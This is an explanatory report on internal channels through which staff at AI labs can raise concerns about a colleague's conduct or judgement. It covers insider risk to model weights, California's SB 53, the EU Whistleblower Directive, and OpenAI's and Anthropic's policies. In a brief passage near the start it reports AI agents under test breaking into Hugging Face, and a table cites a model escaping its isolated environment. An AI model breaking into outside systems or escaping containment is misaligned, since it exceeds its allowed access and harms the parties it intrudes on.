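# Internal reporting channels for concerning behaviour by AI researchers

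## What colleagues may notice, and why it matters in an AI lab

An internal reporting channel lets people in an organisation raise a concern with someone who has the authority to look into it. Employers run such channels for fraud, harassment and unsafe equipment. The channels described here have the narrower purpose of letting staff at a company that builds advanced AI systems speak up about a researcher whose behaviour worries colleagues.

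In a hypothetical case, a researcher has access to a model's weights, the numerical values that determine its behaviour and that anyone would need to run a copy. The researcher has slept four or five hours a night for two months. One teammate sees messages the researcher sends at 4 a.m. Another notices that changes went into a training run without two required reviews. A third has stopped raising objections in meetings because the researcher dismisses them all. None of the three knows what the others have seen. Each can think of a harmless explanation, such as a deadline, a forgotten form or a bad month, and each may be right. Together, though, their observations would justify at least a conversation, and perhaps a pause in the researcher's access to the weights.

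### Four concerns that people confuse

The teammates could describe their worry in several ways, and the description matters because it decides who should hear it.

| Kind of concern | What the person raising it believes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct concern | Someone has broken a law, rule or safety procedure, or is about to | The researcher made changes to a training run without the required reviews |
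| Judgement concern | Someone's decisions have become unreliable, whatever the cause and whether or not they broke a rule | The researcher now dismisses objections that they would have welcomed a few months ago |
| Safety concern about a model | An AI system does something dangerous, or could | A model under test finds a way out of its isolated environment |
| Disagreement with a company decision | The lab has chosen badly | The lab plans a release that some staff think premature |

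One recent episode shows how closely related these kinds of concern can be. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Alarm about what such agents might do next is a safety concern about a model. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that independent researchers later found further incidents which, they say, the company knew about and kept quiet. That is a complaint about a company decision. Neither concern is about a colleague. If an engineer had deleted the logs, however, that would be a conduct concern. If a team lead had spent weeks dismissing alarms that everyone else on the team took seriously, that would be a judgement concern, even if the lead had followed every written rule.

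Disagreement, above all, needs to be kept separate from concerning behaviour. *'Gambling with our lives'* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes how some employees at the leading labs began pressing their executives to pause development after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about AI. Neither wanting a pause nor thinking it foolish shows, by itself, that an employee's judgement is failing.

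Concerns about a colleague's conduct or judgement need their own reporting channel. Engineers can test a model without asking who first worried about it, and executives can debate a release date in an open meeting, but a concern about a colleague identifies a person, and a mistaken one can damage that person's career. It may also involve illness, bereavement or drinking, which are not the whole team's business. The obvious recipient is the line manager, who may be the person concerned or a close friend of theirs. Different people also tend to see different parts of the problem, as in the invented case, so someone has to be able to put their observations together.

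Within that route, the two concerns still call for different questions. For a conduct concern, the lab mostly needs to establish what happened, such as whether the reviews took place. For a judgement concern, it needs to know whether the person can do the job safely now and in the near future. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), which applies lessons from personnel security to AI systems, sets out a widely used model in which a trustworthy person has benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. An exhausted researcher can keep their good intentions and integrity while becoming less competent and consistent. If a lab hands that case to investigators who look for thieves, it will treat a tired colleague as a suspect, and nobody will investigate a real theft that is referred to a wellbeing adviser.

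Security definitions can include people who mean no harm. The US National Insider Threat Task Force's 2012 definition, quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", and guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA includes carelessness and mistakes. So on paper, a lab's insider-risk programme may already cover concerns about a colleague's judgement. But staff may not think to go to that programme with a worry about a friend's sleep.

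### Terms

The *reporter* is the person who raises a concern about a colleague, and the *subject* is that colleague. "Subject" implies nothing about guilt. *Impairment* means a reduced ability to do one's work safely, for example through illness, exhaustion or substance use. It is one possible cause of a judgement concern, and the reporter does not need to identify it.

The recipient of a *confidential* report knows who wrote it but keeps the name from others, whereas even the recipient of an *anonymous* report cannot identify the author. People often use the words interchangeably, which can lead to broken promises. In the invented case, a recipient who knows that the report came from the second teammate can go back and ask which reviews were missing. That is harder with an anonymous note, unless the system allows messages in both directions. Anonymity may also protect the author less than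 it seems to. If only three people attend the meetings, the subject of the report can probably guess who wrote it.

*Good faith* means having a reasonable belief, not proof, that the concern may be true. A reporter who turns out to be wrong still acted in good faith if the belief was reasonable at the time. *Retaliation* is any harm done to someone because they reported a concern or helped with an inquiry, including dismissal, a negative performance review or being quietly removed from a project.

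All of this is internal reporting, because the concern stays inside the organisation, at least at first. Whistleblowing here means taking a concern to a regulator or the press. The two differ in who can act on the information. A regulator can compel a company to change its practice, but would rarely be the right body to ask whether a researcher needs time off.

### What one researcher can affect

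In most offices, a colleague who sleeps badly and argues too much is a problem for the team. At an AI lab, how serious the problem is depends on what that colleague can access. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) notes that employees who use a lab's internal models often have access to training infrastructure, safety evaluation pipelines, security controls and model weights. Some also work with "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the safety filters of the public product.

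Theft of a model's weights is the most obvious hazard. RAND, an American research organisation, judged in 2024 that an outsider who obtains them gains a nearly unrestrained ability to abuse the model. The lab cannot recall a copy once it has left. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, lists insiders among the most significant risks for weight theft and cites RAND's advice to reduce the number of people with access. Securing the weights does not fully protect insights about how to build better models. Later work by RAND notes that these are also found in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

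Delaney and colleagues describe how a rogue employee could do slower damage by poisoning the data, practice environments or automated graders used to train the next model. The effects could compound over time and be hard to detect. Their guide is about deliberate acts, but a researcher who skips reviews could also introduce a corrupted dataset or a broken grader by accident, and the next model would still learn from it.

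Concerning behaviour can also affect the safety tests and evidence on which a lab bases a release. One person can do much of the work of choosing which tests to run, deciding whether an odd result is a bug, and writing the summary that executives read. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October 2026, had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework (the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities) and had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier releases, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). The account gives no reason to doubt his work, but an unreliable person in such a post could affect many decisions before anyone reread the evidence.

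It is hard to tell from outside how much any one researcher can do. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* carries a Reuters report in which five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the weights. Both accounts can be true. A lab can also require two people to approve a sensitive operation, which reduces what one tired or hostile person can do alone, though it helps less if the second person has learned not to object.

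### What monitoring software misses

Labs can monitor their systems with software. User behaviour analytics flags when a person's activity departs from an expected pattern, and data loss prevention checks for protected material leaving the organisation. Martin and Mercer list both among the measures that protect an organisation after it has granted someone access, along with confidential channels through which colleagues and managers can raise concerns about a person who is behaving unusually.

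Colleagues can notice behaviour that monitoring software misses. Software relies on recorded events, and the record may show only that an authorised person approved a run, whether the decision was sound or reckless. Contempt for objections in a meeting leaves no record. Gradual change is especially hard for software to detect, because a tool that keeps updating its baseline may come to classify a slow drift as normal. A teammate who has worked with someone for two years can remember how that person used to behave.

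Colleagues also have an advantage over checks at the point of hiring because they can notice changes after someone joins. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned to harmful activity after joining. This count leaves out any well-trained infiltrators who were never found, but it suggests that a clean background check is weak evidence of how someone will behave in their third year in the job.

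The indictment of a Google engineer alleged that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files over roughly a year before the company confronted him in December 2023. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that, according to prosecutors, he first copied material into a notes application and converted it to PDF to avoid detection. Prosecutors also said that he had a fellow employee scan his badge three times so that he would seem to be in the building. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The company's controls were therefore slow, and a colleague encountered something odd firsthand, but this apparently led to no action at the time.

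An OpenAI employee found a hidden recorder behind a television in an executive conference room around 30 September 2026, according to the criminal complaint summarised in Mint's *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* Authorities have charged an OpenAI engineer, who has not been convicted, and OpenAI has said it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took weights. The discovery shows that alert staff are useful, but we can't tell from it whether anyone had noticed a change in a colleague, which is much harder to notice and to say aloud.

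Both cases concern alleged deliberate wrongdoing. There is no comparable public case of failing judgement at an AI lab, but there are signs of strain. SBS's *AI 기업, 우리 목숨 걸고 도박"…안전 우려에 떠나는 연구원들* relays a September 2026 Financial Times report that several staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, had taken sick leave for stress. It also relays a Google DeepMind employee's description of many people leaving or taking mental-health leave. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* draws on the same reporting and adds a former institute employee's view that believing one's work to be the most important in the world can make for a stressful and sometimes toxic culture. Hieu Pham, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2026, called his deteriorating mental health "real, miserable, scary, and dangerous" in a post quoted in Hindustan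 Times' *‘I am burnt out’*. None of these accounts shows that anybody's work became unsafe, and people who take leave or resign may be exercising good judgement. Still, a lab should expect some judgement concerns when people work long hours with heavy responsibility.

### Early warning and its costs

The central tension in designing these channels is that a lab wants to hear about real danger early, before anyone is sure, but the lower the threshold for a report, the more often colleagues will report somebody who is fine.

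Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab has 1,000 researchers and that five of them become dangerously unreliable in a given year. Colleagues report four of the five. They also report, in good faith but mistakenly, 2% of the other 995, or about 20 people. The lab now has reports on about 24 people, of whom only one in six is dangerously unreliable. If it asks staff to report only when they feel certain, the mistaken reports might drop to five, but the correct ones might drop to two, leaving three unreliable researchers at work with their access intact. Real rates could be better or worse. As long as dangerous cases are rare, though, a single report justifies investigating a researcher but is weak grounds for punishing them.

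Watching colleagues for signs of trouble can also do harm. If a lab invites staff to log each other's moods and bedtimes, it has set up a system of surveillance, and people will hide their difficulties from the colleagues best placed to help. Reporters may also start to diagnose. A colleague can observe that "she has approved three runs without reading the results", but "she is manic" is a medical claim that a machine-learning engineer has no training to make, and a manager who acts on it has begun a medical inquiry that nobody involved is qualified to conduct.

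A channel can also be used against dissenters, because persistence in an unpopular argument is easy to redescribe as instability or a breach of the rules. Outsiders may struggle to tell enforcement from reprisal. According to Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026), OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers by saying that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, objected that everything depended on the kind of information, according to 爱范儿. The public statements do not settle the point.

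### The state of the evidence

No AI lab appears to have published data on how many reports of a colleague's declining judgement it receives, how many prove well founded, or what happens to the people involved. The public information about the labs is mostly policy text, company statements and journalism. The journalism relies heavily on unnamed employees and tends to cover cases that went badly, rather than concerns that a manager resolved informally.

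Personnel security has decades of practice with human insiders but limited scientific evidence. Martin and Mercer, who write from inside the field, call the evidence base "flimsy" and say that practitioners still struggle to find valid and reliable predictors of emerging insider risk. Much of the more directly relevant evidence on reporting colleagues therefore has to come from medicine, aviation, nuclear work and biosecurity, where people have studied for longer what staff do when a co-worker seems unfit or unsafe. The comparison is imperfect because doctors and pilots are licensed and outside bodies can judge their fitness to practise, while AI researchers have no equivalent.

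Better data may become available to regulators but not to the public. Delaney and colleagues recommend that labs report confidentially to regulators on how they flag, review and respond to employees who show concerning behaviour, and include aggregate figures such as the number of people flagged. They recommend confidentiality because a detailed account of a lab's defences could help a malicious insider.

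## What the law requires and what AI labs now offer

Lawmakers have written almost nothing about how an AI lab should handle a worry about a colleague. California requires the largest AI developers to run an anonymous internal channel, and the European Union requires employers with 50 or more workers to run a confidential one, but both rules mainly concern reports that a company is breaking the law or endangering the public. OpenAI and Anthropic have published reporting policies that also focus on rule-breaking and risks from models. In the invented case, these laws and policies would give the three teammates a reasonable idea of what to do about the missing reviews, but much less guidance on the 4 a.m. messages or the dismissed objections.

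### California's anonymous channel

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its duties depend on a company's size, and only large frontier developers have to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's definitions. A *frontier developer* has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A *large frontier developer* also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

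Outsiders cannot easily tell which labs qualify, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they use to train a model. On 26 January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis of the act, named OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer. Labs have since trained newer models, so the list may well be longer now.

The channel is for *covered employees*, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and unauthorised access to weights that leads to injury or loss of property. LawAI points out that a broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide between them.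 In the invented case, a teammate who tests models for dangerous abilities would probably qualify, but one who keeps training runs fast and cheap might not, even though that person is better placed to notice a missing review. Contractors are not covered, although labs often hire them to test models for safety.

Under Labor Code section 1107.1, as published by FindLaw, a covered employee can use the channel to report that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's rules on transparency and safety. A risk is catastrophic only if the model is likely to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping someone create a weapon of mass destruction, by committing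 a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. LawAI fears that this definition will deter people from reporting, since nobody can calculate in advance how many people a new kind of risk will hurt.

Both kinds of information are about the company, so someone worried about a colleague has to connect that person's behaviour to the company's obligations. This is sometimes easy, because a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights and ensures that staff follow its procedures. If the company commits in its framework to two reviews before anyone changes a training run, a researcher who skips them may have put the company in breach, but SB 53 does not cover reviews that are only a team's informal practice.

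The reporter needs only to believe in good faith that the information shows one of these problems. The developer must then send the reporter a monthly update on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, the developer must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter has accused.

This last duty makes sense for a warning about a dangerous model, because it stops managers from hiding bad news, but it is less suitable for a report about a person. The wording covers the disclosures themselves, not just summaries. If a teammate reported the missing reviews and added that the researcher had started drinking, the lab would need to separate the two matters early or risk sending the researcher's private troubles to the board. A director who is a close friend of the researcher would still receive the report.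 Section 1107.1 also gives the subject of a report no right to see an accusation or reply to it.

The reporter's protection is also incomplete. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not expressly forbid companies to identify anonymous reporters, and that identifying them is easier if the channel is restricted to a small group. It also finds that good faith is enough to use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires *reasonable cause to believe* that the information shows a violation or a danger. Someone with an honest but weakly supported worry could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under that section if the company identified and punished them.

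Employees outside the covered group can still rely on section 1102.5, California's general whistleblowing law. It forbids retaliation against any employee who tells a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, about something they reasonably believe violates the law. This would seem to cover a report that a researcher has stolen files, but it would not cover a report that the researcher is worn out, because that doesn't violate any law.

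SB 53 helps covered employees in court. Once they show that their report probably contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Fines are a weaker deterrent, since LawAI puts the maximum for violating the whistleblower protections at $10,000, compared with $1 million for other violations of the act. Companies must also tell covered employees about their rights, through either a permanent workplace notice or a yearly written notice that each employee acknowledges. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, counts such notices among the law's useful features.

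From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. It need not include concerns that a lab receives and resolves internally, so it is unlikely to show how well the internal channels work.

### The European rules

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, sets firmer deadlines. The recipient of an internal report must acknowledge it within seven days. Within three months of the acknowledgement, the organisation must tell the person who reported what it has done or plans to do, and why. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies the Directive to reports that someone has infringed the Act. An employee who reports a colleague for falsifying a safety evaluation could therefore have protection if the AI Act requires that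 evaluation.

The Directive differs from SB 53 in two ways that matter for reports about people. It requires organisations to keep the reporter's identity confidential, but lets each member state decide whether organisations must also accept anonymous reports. It also gives the person reported the presumption of innocence, a right to be heard, and confidentiality while an investigation continues.

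A judgement concern would still usually fall outside the Directive, because it need not involve a breach of EU law. The Directive's preamble also says that member states may send purely interpersonal grievances, such as a quarrel between the reporter and another worker, to other procedures. The deadlines set an outer limit for ordinary cases. A lab that took the full three months would respond far too slowly to an urgent case, such as a concern about a researcher who can copy a model's weights.

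### What Congress has proposed

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI employees. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would be the first, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the act by unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that any one senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The defence bill was also unfinished at the start of December.

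The act would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues consider this a much better fit for AI than California's threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion. The act would also cover reports of security vulnerabilities, which Legal 500 describes as lapses that may allow AI technology to be stolen, hacked or acquired by a foreign entity. That could help someone who is worried about a colleague, such as an engineer who tells a manager that a teammate keeps leaving weights on an unprotected machine, whether or not the teammate means any harm.

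Accounts of the bill differ on contractors. Legal 500 says it covers them, while Sayidali and colleagues describe their inclusion as an improvement made in the defence-bill version. Both versions are meant to stop employers from punishing people who speak up, so a lab could presumably comply without building a new reporting channel.

Congress could also displace SB 53, which includes a provision that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor by 17 September 2026.

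Federal pre-emption has since become less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the bill that contains the safety provisions, so that it would override only state laws that are less strict. The Democrats also won majorities in both houses in November. A lab in California should therefore assume that SB 53's channel duties still apply. How a future federal law would affect those duties is less clear, because they are in California's Labor Code, separate from the rules on safety frameworks and incident reports that Congress has mostly been debating.

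### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI first published a whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after criticism of its exit agreements for departing staff. The current version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dates from 12 January 2026. It applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, so it covers many people whom SB 53 leaves out.

OpenAI divides concerns into misconduct and AI safety. Misconduct is conduct that violates the law or a company policy, or creates a workplace health and safety risk. Examples include harassment, theft, bypassing access controls and intentional violations of the company's AI safety policies. Misconduct does not include "purely interpersonal issues unless they raise policy or legal violations". An AI safety concern is a good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples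 are a model that behaves unsafely and a gap in the process for launching models.

OpenAI staff can take a misconduct concern to their manager, Compliance, HR, Legal or the company's security investigators, and a recipient who cannot resolve it should pass it on to someone who can. Staff can also use the Integrity Line, which accepts spoken and written reports at any hour, including anonymous ones. The line has existed since April 2024, according to the company's announcement of the revised policy (OpenAI, 2026). Compliance runs it and can exchange messages with an anonymous reporter. OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify the person.

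OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to an investigation team, who collect documents and interview the people involved. The investigators try to determine whether anyone violated a law or policy, discuss their findings with HR and others who need to know, and agree the outcome with an appropriate manager. Unless there are extenuating circumstances, OpenAI updates the reporter within 30 days of the report. In some cases, including those involving harassment or retaliation, it may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether they need support or have suffered retaliation.

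None of these deadlines applies to an AI safety concern. OpenAI prefers staff to raise such concerns in the normal course of work, but they can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance consults experts and considers whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can refer the matter to senior leadership, to an internal Safety Advisory Group, or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to follow up with anonymous reporters and tell them when the review has ended, but does not say how long that might take.

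An appendix for the EU adds some protections. OpenAI will not reveal a reporter's identity to anyone beyond authorised staff without the reporter's explicit consent, unless the law requires it. The appendix does not mention the Directive's limits of seven days and three months, but the target of two business days for misconduct is well within the seven-day limit.

### How well OpenAI's policy meets the standard

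The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy and discussed its findings with the company. OpenAI said it was already working on a revision. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) concludes that the revised policy "significantly or partially" addresses 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. It calls the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company has published. AIWI describes the assessment as preliminary, and the count does not distinguish recommendations OpenAI adopted in full from those it adopted in part.

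AIWI credits OpenAI for putting Compliance at the centre of the process. Under the old policy the Legal team had that role, which AIWI saw as a conflict of interest because a company's lawyers have to protect the company. AIWI also welcomes the new deadlines and the separate category for AI safety.

Several of AIWI's remaining criticisms of OpenAI's policy would matter to someone thinking of reporting a senior colleague. The policy does not explain how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives. It gives reporters no way to appeal the outcome. The promise to obtain consent before sharing a reporter's identity appears only in the EU appendix, so an employee in San Francisco cannot tell whether it applies to them. OpenAI also does not say how it will monitor whether the system works. AIWI adds that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable, since American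 employment contracts usually allow either side to end the relationship at will.

AIWI also compared the policy with SB 53 and found no commitment to monthly updates, to quarterly reports to officers and directors, or to a separate procedure for misconduct by senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice. The gap in updates looks wider than AIWI suggests, because AIWI credits OpenAI with an update within 30 days, which OpenAI promises only for misconduct. A warning about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 was mainly meant to encourage, would normally count as an AI safety concern rather than misconduct. AIWI is slightly too strict in treating the annual notice of employees' rights as missing, since the statute would also accept a notice permanently on display.

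AIWI campaigns for stronger protection, and its co-leader Karl Koch co-wrote the article on the federal bill with two others, so AIWI's assessment and the article are not independent of each other. Readers can still check most of AIWI's criticisms of OpenAI against the published text.

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has published a narrower policy, which covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of commitments on managing the risks of increasingly capable models. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the first public version, from December 2025. Employees and board members could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside company that runs reporting hotlines. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the RSP, or to Anthropic's president if they were about that officer. Research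 partners could apparently use the channel too.

Anthropic released a revised version to staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March. Anthropic says the revision expands the reporting channels and lets employees make informal inquiries about possible violations of the RSP. These inquiries could be especially useful to someone who isn't sure what they have seen. For example, an employee could ask whether the RSP requires a second reviewer for a particular kind of change without accusing anyone of a violation, as a formal report would.

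Anthropic has separate policies for other kinds of misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or coming to work drunk. These policies were not public when AIWI wrote in December 2025, so outsiders could read how an employee should report a missed safety evaluation but not how to report a colleague for any of these.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three ways for staff to raise AI safety concerns: an emergency system for incidents in which someone may be using Anthropic's services to cause harm, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and the anonymous channel for reporting violations of the RSP. None is designed for concerns about a colleague, and the forum would be a particularly bad place to name one.

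Anthropic deserves some credit for committing to monitor the policy and review it internally and externally. In December 2025, AIWI called Anthropic the first frontier AI company to make this commitment publicly, but noted that it had given few details about what it would measure.

### What the other labs disclose

Much less is public about the other large developers. In December 2025 AIWI said that four of the six major AI companies did not publish their whistleblowing policies, and that Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had released either nothing or only fragments. In January 2026 it again listed Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as not having published their policies.

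A company may have a reporting channel even if it has not published a policy. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft are listed on American exchanges, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires them to give employees a confidential, anonymous way to report questionable accounting. Large employers commonly use a single hotline for accounting, harassment and many other complaints. But without a published policy, a researcher considering a job at one of these labs cannot check who would read a report about a colleague, or how quickly. AIWI thought it unlikely that companies with unpublished policies had stronger systems than OpenAI's 2024 one. That is a reasonable guess about companies' incentives, but weak evidence about what happens to any particular report.

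### Where a report of failing judgement would go

The table shows where each of the teammates' observations would go if the researcher's employer is subject to SB 53 or has adopted the relevant policy.

| What the teammates noticed | SB 53 channel | OpenAI's policy | Anthropic's RSP policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes went into a training run without two required reviews | Covered if the lab's published framework promises those reviews | A misconduct report | Covered if the RSP requires those reviews |
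| The researcher sleeps four or five hours a night and sends messages at 4 a.m. | Not covered | Possibly a workplace health and safety risk | Not covered |
| The researcher dismisses every objection | Covered only if it leads to a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Unclear | Covered only if it leads to a breach of the RSP |

OpenAI's policy offers the most room for a judgement concern. It encourages staff to speak up about something that "feels off" and might break a rule or create a serious health or safety risk. Those who are unsure whether they saw misconduct should "tell us anyway". When employees dislike a decision, OpenAI suggests they ask whether the person who made it had good intentions, reasoned soundly and allowed a meaningful debate. If so, disagreement alone is no sign that anything has gone wrong. A teammate who has watched the researcher dismiss every objection for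 two months might well answer no to the last part. This test separates a judgement concern from an ordinary dispute better than anything in the legislation.

Once OpenAI accepts the report, its investigators try to establish whether someone violated a law or policy. Working while exhausted may violate neither, so they could correctly find no violation and close the case while the researcher still has access to the weights. OpenAI also warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague, and early signs of failing judgement are often vague. It could also be unclear whether the missing reviews count as misconduct. OpenAI's general definition covers any breach of company policy, but where it mentions its AI safety policies it refers to *intentional* violations, and a tired researcher may have forgotten the reviews.

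The teammate could instead present the matter as an AI safety concern, especially if the researcher decides which tests a model must pass. Compliance would then consider whether the right people were making the decision with enough information. But the researcher may have the right role and all the relevant information, and still be in no state to weigh it. Somebody would have to ask about the researcher as well as the decision to discover that.

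At OpenAI, a concern about a researcher's behaviour would probably go to the researcher's manager or HR. Either could handle it well, but the published policy does not specify who may pause the researcher's access while they find out more, or when to arrange a fitness-for-duty assessment, in which a qualified clinician evaluates whether a person can do a particular job safely. They would also have to respect the legal limits on asking employees about their health. OpenAI's employee handbooks may contain more guidance.

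At Anthropic, the teammate would need a channel other than the RSP policy. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans for an insider threat programme that would encourage staff to report risks. That programme might be the right place to report the concern if the researcher had begun copying files, but not if the researcher were only exhausted.

Reporters also have the least protection when their concern is purely about a colleague's judgement. SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic dangers and violations of the act, and California's general law protects reports of illegality. OpenAI's promise goes further by forbidding retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, which it defines as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that an AI safety concern needs more attention. A teammate who mentions the missing reviews can probably meet that definition, but one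 who reports only that a colleague has stopped listening cannot be sure of protection.

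## Why colleagues stay silent

Someone worried about a colleague must get through several steps before the concern reaches anyone who can act on it. *The Unresponsive Bystander* (1970), by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, examines why witnesses to emergencies often fail to help and describes five such steps. The witness must notice that something is happening, interpret it as a problem, feel responsible for dealing with it, choose what to do, and do it. In a lab, the fourth step means choosing which channel to report through. If the person stops at any step, no report reaches the lab.

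The three teammates in the invented case may have stopped at different steps. The one who sees the 4 a.m. messages may be so used to them that they no longer seem odd. The one who found the missing reviews may have assumed that someone forgot a form. The one who has given up objecting may be sure that something is wrong, but assume that the manager is already dealing with it. A better hotline wouldn't help any of them, because none of them wants to use one yet.

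Latané and Darley wrote about emergencies that last minutes, but a worry about a colleague can last for months, and the person worrying may go back and forth between the steps. The model is therefore only a rough guide to which step keeps people from reporting.

### Noticing a slow change

Teammates may remember how someone used to behave, but that helps only if something prompts them to compare it with how the person behaves now. When a researcher goes from two careful reviews to two hurried ones, then to one, then to none, each day looks much like the one before. A colleague returning from three months of leave may notice the change more easily than one who was there throughout.

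The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar drift at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The design of the space shuttle's booster rockets did not allow for any damage to the rubber seals in their joints. When a seal came back eroded from an early flight, engineers analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and NASA kept flying. Each safe return made further damage easier to accept, a process Vaughan called the *normalisation of deviance*. In January 1986 a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke up, killing its crew of seven. Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules and had recorded the damage openly.

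Vaughan studied how a group judged a piece of equipment, but a team could come to accept a person's behaviour in the same way. If a training run goes well after a researcher skips a review, colleagues may see the next skipped review as a harmless habit. Someone who joins later may never learn that the team used to work differently.

People can also fail to notice concerning behaviour when noticing it would harm their own interests. Max Bazerman and Ann Tenbrunsel, who study ethical decisions in business, call this *motivated blindness* in their book *Blind Spots* (2011). The observer does not knowingly hide anything, as they would in a cover-up. A teammate whose own paper depends on a researcher's results has a reason not to look too closely at how the researcher got them, and so does the manager who hired the researcher and argued for their promotion. Threatening to punish staff who fail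 to report would do little about this, since they don't believe they have anything to report. Motivated blindness is also hard to prove, because someone who deliberately looked away will give the same account afterwards as someone who honestly missed the behaviour.

### Deciding that it is a problem

People who notice something odd often look to others to find out whether it matters. In a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of the students who sat alone reported it. When two of the experimenters' assistants sat in the room and ignored the smoke, only one student in ten did. Mayer, Nurmohamed and colleagues (2013) expect employees to take similar cues from their supervisor and co-workers, because reporting is risky and its outcome uncertain. A whole team can therefore be privately worried while each member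 takes the others' calm as a sign that all is well.

Doubt stops people from reporting even where reporting is compulsory. US government staff who hold security clearances must report behaviour by cleared colleagues that could be a security concern, yet they seldom do. Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003) investigated the reasons in *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, a study for PERSEREC, the Defense Department's research centre on personnel security. They interviewed 45 security and other managers at 20 federal agencies, and held focus groups with supervisors and ordinary employees.

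The participants said they would readily report a serious security breach, but they were much more hesitant to report money troubles, substance abuse and emotional problems. Security managers wanted to hear about these problems because they can lead people to disclose secrets. Many participants could not see how a colleague's private difficulties related to national security. They also found the rules too vague, since employees told to report "information with potentially serious security significance" must decide for themselves what is serious. "You don't want to play God," one supervisor said, adding that people tend to give a colleague the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases.

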